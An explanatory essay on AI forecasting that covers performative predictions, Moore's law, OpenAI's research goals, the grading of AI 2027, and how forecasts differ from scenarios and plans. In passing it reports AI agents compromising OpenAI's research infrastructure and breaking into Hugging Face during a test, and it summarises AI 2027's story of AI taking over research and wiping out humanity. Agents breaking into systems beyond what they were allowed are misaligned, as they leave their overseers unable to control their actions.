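The comparison also can't show whether accurate short-range forecasters make better long-range forecasts, because nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the same people's accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will be almost the same, at 0.0001 and 0.0081. If he does, both groups will score very badly, at 0.98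 and 0.83.

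## When a forecast changes what it predicts

Comparing forecasts with outcomes, as the Forecasting Research Institute plans to do in 2030 and 2050, is a fair test only if the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. Weather forecasts don't change the weather, but people invest, pass laws or change careers in response to forecasts about AI, and those responses can make a forecast come true or stop it from coming true.

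A self-fulfilling forecast makes its outcome more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2020), a machine-learning paper, gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A self-defeating forecast makes its outcome less likely. If drivers hear that a road will be jammed, many take another route and the road stays clear. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this reason, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

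### Moore's law as a plan

In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked several measures of his industry's progress and noticed that the number of transistors per chip followed a smooth curve. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the curve predicted progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote it into its official roadmap. Companies, investors and governments could then plan around the same dates. For example, a firm that made equipment for chip factories knew several years ahead roughly what its customers would need.

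Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", a remark that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes from a later work. He explained that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they didn't stay close to the curve.

The long success of Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because thousands of engineers were working to keep the trend going. AI developers also fear falling behind, so they may do the same for a measure they all watch, such as METR's time horizon. But planning can't sustain a rate of progress that is physically or technically impossible, and chip makers would have failed if the roadmap had set a goal of doubling the number of transistors every month.

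### Forecasts that stay true after people respond

A forecaster can allow for people's responses by looking for a forecast that will still be right after they have read it. Let f(p) be the chance of an event after she publishes a probability of p. Her forecast is self-consistent, or "stable", if:

f(p) = p

Suppose a serious cyber incident at a country's hospitals has a 60% chance of happening if nobody is warned. Hospitals take more precautions when the forecast is higher, so each 10 points of forecast probability lowers the chance by 5 points. If the forecast is p, the chance of an incident is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, which equals p only when p is 40%. The table shows what happens if the forecaster publishes this or another number.

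| Published forecast | Chance of an incident | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.239 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

If the forecaster publishes 60%, her honest estimate of the danger without a warning, the chance falls to 30%. Over 100 such cases, she would prevent about 30 incidents but appear badly overconfident. She would get a better score by publishing 40%, but would prevent only about 20 incidents. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people make some predictions to prevent the predicted outcome, as when a doctor identifies a patient at risk of a disease. Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge such warnings.

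Publishing a forecast of 100% would prevent even more incidents at first. But hospitals would soon stop believing a forecaster who was wrong nine times out of ten, and the formula would no longer describe how they respond.

She might find the self-consistent forecast by trial and error. If she publishes 60% and sees a 30% rate of incidents, she can publish 30% next time. That leads to a rate of 45%, publishing 45% leads to 37.5%, and so on towards 40%. This fails if hospitals react too strongly. If each 10 points in the forecast lowered the chance of an incident by 12 points, a forecast of 60% would bring the chance down to zero, and a forecast of zero would bring it back to 60%. She could alternate between them forever, although a forecast of about 27% would be self-consistent.

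In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Their proofs assume that these reactions change smoothly as the forecast changes, but governments' reactions often don't. Suppose officials act only if the forecast chance of an incident is at least 50%, and acting cuts the actual chance from 60% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a 60% chance, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to a 10% chance, so no forecast is correct.

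Perdomo avoids this problem by letting the forecaster choose at random between numbers, and shows that the forecaster can always efficiently find a valid rule for doing so. This is an elegant answer to Morgenstern, but a minister would have little use for a forecast chosen partly by chance. The method also relies on many observations of how people respond to forecasts, which nobody can collect for forecasts of the first AGI.

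### Accurate forecasts that do harm

An event can have several self-consistent forecasts, some much worse for the public than others. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The more likely a run seems, the more customers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent here, because whichever one the newspaper publishes will match the resulting probability of a run.

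Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score doesn't favour the harmless one. A newspaper that cared only about its score would announce that a run is certain. By the formula in the example, this would make a run 94.6% likely and lower the expected score to 0.054, the best available.

Forecasts of an AI race could work in a similar way. If a government believes that a rival country will soon build AGI, it may speed up its own programme and cut safety testing. The rival may then do the same, and the original forecast will look accurate.

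Even when only one forecast is self-consistent, a proper score may not reward it. In the hospital example, the forecaster scores slightly better by publishing 42.5% than 40%, because the exaggeration moves the true chance further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. That gain is tiny, but Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design scores that almost remove the problem if the forecaster's influence is limited. They also prove that this can't be done in general for questions with more than two possible answers, such as what year AGI will arrive. Prediction markets come closer to self-consistent forecasts, but a market could still settle on the 90% chance of a bank run.

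### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that "We may totally fail at this goal", according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. But a journalist at The Information called these dates a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

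In a later post for OpenAI, Altman and Pachocki stated an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy. Yet in September 2026 OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) repeated the claim.

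A company can sensibly pursue a goal with only a 30% chance of success, so a goal doesn't necessarily show what the company expects to happen. None of OpenAI's statements gives a probability, and the words "may" and "significant fraction" fit almost any outcome. Someone who enters March 2028 into a table of forecasts as OpenAI's median date is therefore making up a median that OpenAI hasn't given.

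The goal is still useful evidence. OpenAI will assign researchers and chips to it, which makes success more likely, as the roadmap did for Moore's law. The company can also influence whether people think it succeeded. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Someone who expected an intern to work more independently could reasonably say OpenAI had missed the goal.

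Company forecasts can also affect the date by influencing what other people do. The RAND report notes that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and that pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Optimistic forecasts also make regulation seem urgent to governments, and regulation could slow development. It isn't clear in advance which effect will be larger.

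OpenAI could reduce the confusion by publishing its goals and expectations separately, such as "Our goal is March 2028, and we think we have a 35% chance of reaching it." It would also need to publish a test and let outsiders judge the result. Even then, the 35% might not be sincere. A low number could discourage investors and recruits, making success less likely, so executives would have a reason to exaggerate. Outsiders could check the company's calibration only after it had published many such forecasts.

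### What the pauses mean for forecasts

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A forecaster can't predict from a trend in benchmark scores when a company will make such a decision.

A two-week pause may delay progress by less than two weeks. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, so the total dropped by only about 2%. These are OpenAI's own figures for one kind of training, and experiments on weaker models may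 contribute less to progress. Still, a forecaster should ask how the freed chips will be used during a pause before adding its full length to a predicted date.

Longer slowdowns are possible. Altman and Pachocki support an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, and the AI Futures Project published proposals in August and November for pacing AI development.

Because progress could slow down, when AI could reach a milestone is a different question from when it will. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about which it was forecasting. Its supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group now makes its forecasts conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considers more informative than guessing how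 likely various slowdowns are.

Many readers will also need the unconditional forecast. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if somebody does, and a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 41%. A ministry planning worker retraining should use the 41%. Lawmakers deciding whether to slow development should compare the 50% with the 20%, provided the slowdown itself, and not whatever led to it, accounts for the difference.

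A conditional forecast also gives its authors an excuse. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the predicted date, they can say that development was slower than it could have been, which is nearly always true because developers never have unlimited money, chips and staff. The AI Futures Project could limit this excuse by listing in advance which events count as a slowdown, such as two leading developers halting training for at least a month, and how much delay it would expect from each.

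### Forecasters' interests

An AI company that is raising money benefits if investors expect powerful AI soon, but it may prefer to sound cautious when lawmakers are considering strict rules. Researchers and campaigners have interests too, because a group known for predicting rapid progress gains attention and influence if people believe it. The AI Futures Project both predicts very fast progress and recommends policies to slow it down. This doesn't make its forecasts wrong, since someone who sincerely expects danger would naturally do both.

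Honest forecasters can also be biased without noticing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have subconsciously chosen model inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland saw the output of a simpler model before he set some of his inputs. The group also relies partly on AI company employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding, which it thinks are probably too high.

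RAND's report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that universities, governments and civil society each support some of them. Several institutions would help because forecasters and AI companies often share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. But the companies hold the best evidence about AI's role in research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, so outside forecasters can use only what the companies choose to share.

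A forecast from an independent source can still change the outcome, and may have a stronger effect because people respond more to a source they trust. If the hospitals trusted the forecaster enough that each 10 points in the forecast lowered the chance of an incident by 10 points instead of 5, the self-consistent forecast would fall from 40% to 30%.

### Should anyone withhold a forecast?

Some forecasts could do harm even if accurate. Criminals and careless developers would learn what to try from a detailed prediction that a certain training method will soon produce AI with dangerous hacking skills. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information that can cause harm when it spreads. In the Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, specialists rated the question of how to handle such hazards in AI forecasting 4.17 out of 5 for importance, placing it among the top ten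 questions.

OpenAI argues for openness on the grounds that people everywhere need to understand the likely future of advanced AI to have a meaningful say in how it develops. Altman said that publishing the 2028 goal was in the public interest, even though the company might miss it. OpenAI benefits from the publicity, but the argument holds whoever makes it. If only the companies know what they expect, they can prepare for it while workers and governments can't, and nobody outside can check whether their forecasts are any good.

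Withholding a warning also has risks. In the hospital example, it leaves the chance of an incident at 60%. Publishing is therefore a sensible default for forecasts of dates, job losses and general capabilities, because many people need time to prepare and these forecasts give little help to anyone who wants to cause harm.

The case for secrecy is stronger when the details are dangerous and only a few people can act on them. A forecaster who expects AI systems to exploit a particular flaw in hospital software could tell the software's maker first and publish a general warning that doesn't name the flaw. She could also leave the full forecast with a trusted organisation to release after the maker fixes the flaw, so that others could eventually check her reasoning. But she has to decide what is too dangerous to publish, and a company could claim danger as an excuse to hide forecasts that are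 merely embarrassing. An outside reviewer could make that harder if the company agreed to share the full forecasts.

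## Where forecasting ends and other work on the future begins

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated researcher is a goal, but some readers have treated it as a forecast. Readers also mistake stories, plans and exercises about AI for forecasts. A good plan may prepare for an unlikely event, and a useful exercise may train officials for a crisis that never happens, so it would be unfair to judge either by whether the event occurred.

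### What each kind of work asks

In 2004 a working group that included the technology researcher Alan Porter proposed an umbrella term, "technology futures analysis". It covers any process for judging how an emerging technology will develop and what effects it may have, from foresight studies for governments to market intelligence for companies. Cristiano Cagnin and colleagues used a similar umbrella term in 2013, but warned that it did not name a discipline with solid, widely accepted theory.

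The table shows what a health ministry worried about AI-run cyberattacks on hospitals could ask.

| Kind of work | General question | The ministry's question |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | What will happen, and how likely is it? | What is the chance that such an attack closes a hospital by the end of 2028? |
| Foresight | Which futures should we prepare for or try to shape? | How might AI change hospital security over 15 years, and which changes do we want? |
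| Scenario planning | Which plans work in several different futures? | Does our plan still work if attacks become ten times as common? |
| Backcasting | What would have to happen for us to reach a future we want? | If no attack is to close a hospital in 2035, what must be in place by 2032 and by 2029? |
| Roadmapping | Who has to do what, in what order and by when? | When must software makers, hospitals and trainers be ready for a new security standard? |
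| Technology assessment | What would this technology do to people, including those who never chose it? | If AI manages hospital networks, what happens to privacy, staff and costs? |
| Horizon scanning | Which early signs of change have we overlooked? | Are criminals discussing new AI tools, or insurers changing their terms? |
| Threat modelling | Who or what could cause harm, and by what steps? | How could an attacker get from a stolen password to the machines in intensive care? |

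One project often combines several of these methods. A foresight team might scan for early signs of change, build scenarios from them and then backcast from the scenario it prefers. Backcasting and roadmapping both produce a list of dated steps, but backcasters may conclude that nobody can reach the desired future in time. Roadmappers usually accept the goal and coordinate the people who will pursue it, as the chip industry did with Moore's law.

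### Building scenarios

Scenario planners begin with features of the world that matter to their decision but that they can't predict. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, calls these "strategic parameters". The economist Anton Korinek used one parameter, the arrival of AGI, with three values: in about five years, in about 20 years, and business as usual. Anthropic used the difficulty of making AI safe, also with three values. Combining the two parameters gives nine scenarios.

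Planners have to consider parameters in combination because the best value of one can depend on another. For example, someone may prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five because researchers would have longer to make it safe. If safety turns out to be easy, the same person may want the benefits sooner.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development, and their parameters allowed 486 combinations. They examined most parameters separately, which kept the work manageable but could hide interactions between parameters. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, which allowed 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that those scenarios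 predict the future only as well as the experts do.

Planners also need to judge how well a strategy would work in a scenario. They can use threat models, which describe how a disaster could happen, and "theories of victory", which describe how it could be avoided. A theory of victory has to keep working for a long time. If governments hold the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year, the total risk over a century is 63%. If the risk starts at 1% and they cut it by a tenth each year, the total never exceeds about 10%.

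### Five tests that have exceptions

Probabilities don't reliably identify a forecast, although many people consider them the mark of one. Scenario planners used them in their calculation about catastrophe, and economists gave a 14% chance to Karger and colleagues' scenario of rapid AI progress. Russell and Norvig's prediction about chess gave a year but no probability, and almost everyone would call it a forecast. Asking for probabilities is still a good way to improve forecasts.

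Nobody can score some forecasts, such as those of human extinction or of the effects of a rule that never passes. Another proposal, that a forecast must be possible to resolve, would wrongly exclude them. It also wouldn't separate forecasts from plans, because anyone can check whether a milestone on a roadmap was met.

Forecasting includes estimating the chances of improbable events. The median superforecaster in FRI's tournament, for example, gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance. Scenarios can also rely on judgments about probability, and AI 2027 sets its scenario in a year it treats as especially likely. This work does not fit neatly into the distinction some foresight practitioners draw when they say that they study possible futures and forecasters study probable ones.

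A fourth test is whether the work describes the future or recommends what to do about it. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, describes risks and possible futures without recommending policies, though much of it isn't forecasting. A forecaster can recommend something without meaning to. If she tells a company that the chance of an attack is 12%, and both know the company should buy protection if the chance is above 10%, she has in effect recommended buying it.

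A prediction can be a forecast even when the outcome depends on the user's own actions, so the last test does not mark where forecasting ends. Companies forecast their sales, although sales depend on the prices they set, and conditional forecasts exist to compare a user's options. Convergence Analysis notes that a feature one actor must accept can be a choice for another. A start-up has to predict a licensing rule that lawmakers can rewrite, so under this test the same statement about the rule would be a forecast for the start-up but not for the lawmakers.

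These tests work better on individual claims than on whole documents, because a few pages can contain a prediction with a date, an invented conversation and some advice. A reader can ask whether the author expects each claim to come true.

### AI 2027 and its grades

AI 2027 is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over coding and then AI research. By the end of 2027 the systems are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. The story has two endings, and in one, AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030.

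Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a similar story in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years since. That is the impression of a contributor to *AI 2027*, not a measured score of the earlier story's accuracy.

Readers disagreed about what kind of work AI 2027 was. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, which relays a Guardian report, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling it a work of fiction. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) treats 2027 as the date of a "prophesied AGI moment". AI 2027 had presented that year as the most likely one for fully autonomous coding, and Kokotajlo later said that the authors' timelines were already longer when they published it.

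These statements are compatible, because the most likely year can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, then 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and less in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she gives the milestone a 77% chance of arriving after 2027.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's claims about 2025. They scored how fast events were moving compared with the story, with 1 meaning on schedule, so that they could shift the rest of their forecast earlier or later to match. For example, the leading company in the story is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI had reached that value by October, six months after publication, so by a simple calculation its value rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

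| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall pace of about 65% comes from averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer 65% because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they find less informative than measures of ability. Their reason is sensible, but the choice affects the dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. This would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or between roughly May 2027 and July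 2028 at 84%. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some of the grades are also debatable. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the original graph, because forecasters who can substitute a corrected version afterwards can always improve their record. The SWE-bench result is hard to interpret because at least 16% of the problems had faulty tests, so even an excellent programmer might have scored below 85%.

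The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was behind schedule mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting point. One of the project's writers told a reader that they had written the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The low grade therefore isn't good evidence that progress stalled during 2025.

An outside reader graded the predictions more generously. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that those for August 2025 came true in September, a matter of weeks late. A prediction for five months ahead that comes true after six has run at 83% of the predicted pace, which is close to the authors' median. This grader also had to make a choice, and compared the scenario's predicted scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, with actual scores on its successor, OSWorld-Verified.

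The authors judged most of their descriptions of 2025 to be accurate, though they admit that a passage on how developers train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. A more serious problem, raised in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post, is that nobody can grade a claim that an AI system shares its developers' aims until something goes wrong. The danger in the story depends on such claims, so accurate predictions of revenue and benchmark scores are weak evidence about whether AI would turn against people.

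Measuring pace also means assuming that the world is following the path in the story. For example, benchmark scores could rise on schedule without AI ever automating research. The authors recommend checking whether events are taking a different path, but that check is a matter of judgement.

Observer gave a less precise account of the result, reporting that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. The grading post contains no such range. Its closest figures are Kokotajlo's median of 2029 and Lifland's median of the early 2030s, both for the full automation of coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028.

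### Job ratings, possible paths and a rehearsal

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's figure of 47% began in 2013 as a measurement of jobs. It was the approximate share of American workers in occupations that their statistical model rated more than 70% likely to be automatable. Machine-learning researchers helped them label 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne trained the model on these labels, using data on how much each occupation relied on skills such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity, and then applied it to 702 occupations.

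The figure is therefore a rating of jobs, not a prediction of how many will disappear. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss the study as forecasting, which is fair if it is read as a forecast of what machines will be able to do. Many other readers took it as a forecast of unemployment.

A better test of the study is whether its ratings measure susceptibility well. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues rated individual workers' tasks instead of whole occupations and got a figure of 9% for the United States. Future employment figures can't show which method is better, because employment also depends on wages, laws and what customers want.

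The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, says that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply by 2030. One of these is almost bound to happen, so the list is of little use as a forecast, but a government can use it to check whether its plans depend on slow progress. Choosing a single path would have been risky. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Bengio and colleagues had to publish two updates to the January 2025 edition that autumn because AI was advancing faster than a yearly report could follow.

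RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are a way to rehearse decisions. RAND has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, at first about nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Participants usually respond to an invented future crisis, then return to the present to discuss what governments should do now. In 2024 RAND ran a series about AGI, built around a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This finding is evidence about decision makers, and it would be just as useful if nothing in the scenario ever happened.

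Role-playing can also produce forecasts. In experiments that Kesten Green published in 2002, people acting out real conflicts predicted the parties' decisions more accurately than game theorists did. To use its exercises this way, RAND would have to record what each group of players decided and later compare their decisions with those of real governments. The experts in the Delphi study rated simulation and role-play games among the more feasible methods (4.38 out of 5) but well below average in importance (2.91).

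### Why AI makes the lines hard to draw

Unlike a forecaster of battery prices, who has a well-defined quantity to measure, someone who forecasts "AI progress" must first decide what to count. That choice already involves judgements about which abilities matter to society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that intelligence is hard to define even in people, and that AI has unusually many applications, from self-driving cars to personalised medicine, several of which could transform the economy on their own. A study of AI in medicine may need a forecast of what the software can do, an assessment of its effects on patients and a plan for regulating it, and one team may write all three.

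People easily turn measurements of AI into predictions. METR's time horizon describes what an existing model can do, but readers extend the trend into the future. Designing a benchmark also involves some forecasting, because designers want tasks that AI can't do yet but may learn to do before the benchmark is out of date.

Forecasters can also derive dates from conceptual arguments about intelligence, as Ajeya Cotra did from an argument about the human brain in her Biological Anchors model. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post, Scott Alexander found that Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. A tenfold improvement takes almost nine years at the first rate and about two at the second. The argument about brains could therefore be right even though the date was wrong, and the reverse is also possible.

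The same few people do many of these kinds of work. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027, built a timelines model and graded its own predictions. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". The group also helped Epoch AI and the AI Digest, which ran a forecasting survey, write up the results. Eli Lifland ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme, according to Astral Codex Ten, and RAND thanks Kokotajlo and Cotra for comments on its review of AGI forecasting.

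This overlap is understandable in a small field, and people who build models can write more realistic scenarios. But when a scenario, a survey and a model agree, their agreement is weaker evidence if many of the same people worked on them.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The experts in the Delphi study generally agreed that forecasting AI progress is a well-defined field or could become one with enough effort. Most of the methods they suggested were statistical, and their most common questions were about AI's inputs and how to measure its outputs. The agreement is weaker than it sounds because "could become" is an easy standard to meet and the organisers invited only two foresight specialists, one of whom took part.

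Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify scenario analysis inconsistently, placing it outside both statistical and judgmental forecasting in their review of methods but among the judgmental methods in their questionnaire. The panel rated its importance at 3.59, slightly below average, and gave 4.20 to the question of how to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI. They seem to have considered the question more important than this way of answering it.

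RAND would move forecasting closer to planning. Its report advises governments to spend less time debating exact probabilities and to prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. RAND also values forecasting because the process brings scattered information together and clarifies the options.

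Many forecasters reply that a list of possibilities with probabilities is strictly better than the same list without them. Suppose the health ministry can prepare for only one of two attacks. Each would cause $1 billion in damage, which preparation would halve. If the first attack has a 5% chance and the second a 0.5% chance, preparing for the first saves $25 million on average and preparing for the second saves $2.5 million. Without the probabilities, the two look equally urgent. RAND's own approach needs at least a rough estimate of probability, because calling a scenario plausible means judging it likely enough to consider.

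RAND's advice works best when preparation is cheap and useful in many futures. Hospitals that keep offline copies of patient records will be better off after an AI-run attack, an ordinary attack or a flood, so the ministry doesn't need to know which is most likely. But if the ministry is considering an expensive defence against one kind of attack, it has to estimate how likely that attack is, and it should say how weak the estimate is.

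People who favour foresight make the good point that forecasters may leave out whole branches of the future. Suppose a forecaster lists three ways hackers could use AI against hospitals and gives them shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. She hasn't considered that AI agents might attack a hospital without any criminal directing them, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Her numbers add up to 100%, so they leave nothing for that possibility, however carefully she chose them.

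She could reserve 15% for "something else", but people tend to make this category too small. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" far less than they should have. Reserving more probability would improve the forecaster's score, but it wouldn't tell the ministry what to prepare for. To find the missing possibility, she needs to hear from people who know things she doesn't, such as nurses and network engineers.

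Planners can alternate between scenario work and forecasting. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly as a way to find questions worth forecasting. If a strategy works in every scenario, planners don't need to know which one will happen. If it works only when AGI is more than ten years away, they should ask forecasters for the probability of that rather than a general opinion about AI.

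### What a label changes

The main practical effect of calling something a forecast, a scenario or a plan is to determine which standard it has to meet.

| Kind of work | What to check | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Do its probabilities match what happens over many questions? | Events given 90% happen half the time |
| Set of scenarios | Do the futures differ in ways that test the plan? | Every scenario leads to the same decision |
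| Backcast or roadmap | Can people carry out the steps in that order and in time? | Hospitals must install software that nobody has written yet |
| Technology assessment | Does it cover everyone the technology affects? | It counts savings for hospitals but not delays for patients |
| Horizon scan | Does it find changes early enough for people to act? | It lists threats that are already in the newspapers |
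| Threat model | Does it include the routes that attackers would take? | It covers passwords but not suppliers |
| Exercise | Do participants find problems and then fix them? | The same confusion returns a year later |

Critics who apply the wrong standard can be unfair. It would be a mistake to dismiss the "Two Moonshots" exercise because its crisis never happened, or to praise a vivid scenario as accurate because one of its 50 details came true.

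When a dated story isn't clearly labeled as a forecast or as fiction, its writer can claim credit for the details that come true and describe the rest as fiction. AI 2027 made this harder by including numbers in the story, which its team graded in public, including the ones they got wrong.

When authors don't identify their predictions, whoever grades them later has to. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. A scorecard two years later, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source AI models would fade. The grader selected and worded the predictions after seeing two years of events, so another reader could choose a different eight and get a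 different result. The scorecard does specify what evidence would change each verdict, which will make later grading fairer.

Authors could solve most of this problem when they publish by marking each claim they expect to come true, giving it a date and a probability, and leaving the rest as illustration. AI 2027, for example, could have given a probability for the leading company's value and left the conversations in its offices as illustration.

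The people who pay for the work should be just as clear about what they want. If a ministry asks for scenarios, it shouldn't fault them later because most never happened. If it needs to know whether the chance of an attack is above 10%, it should ask for a probability, because descriptions of possible attacks won't tell it how likely one is.
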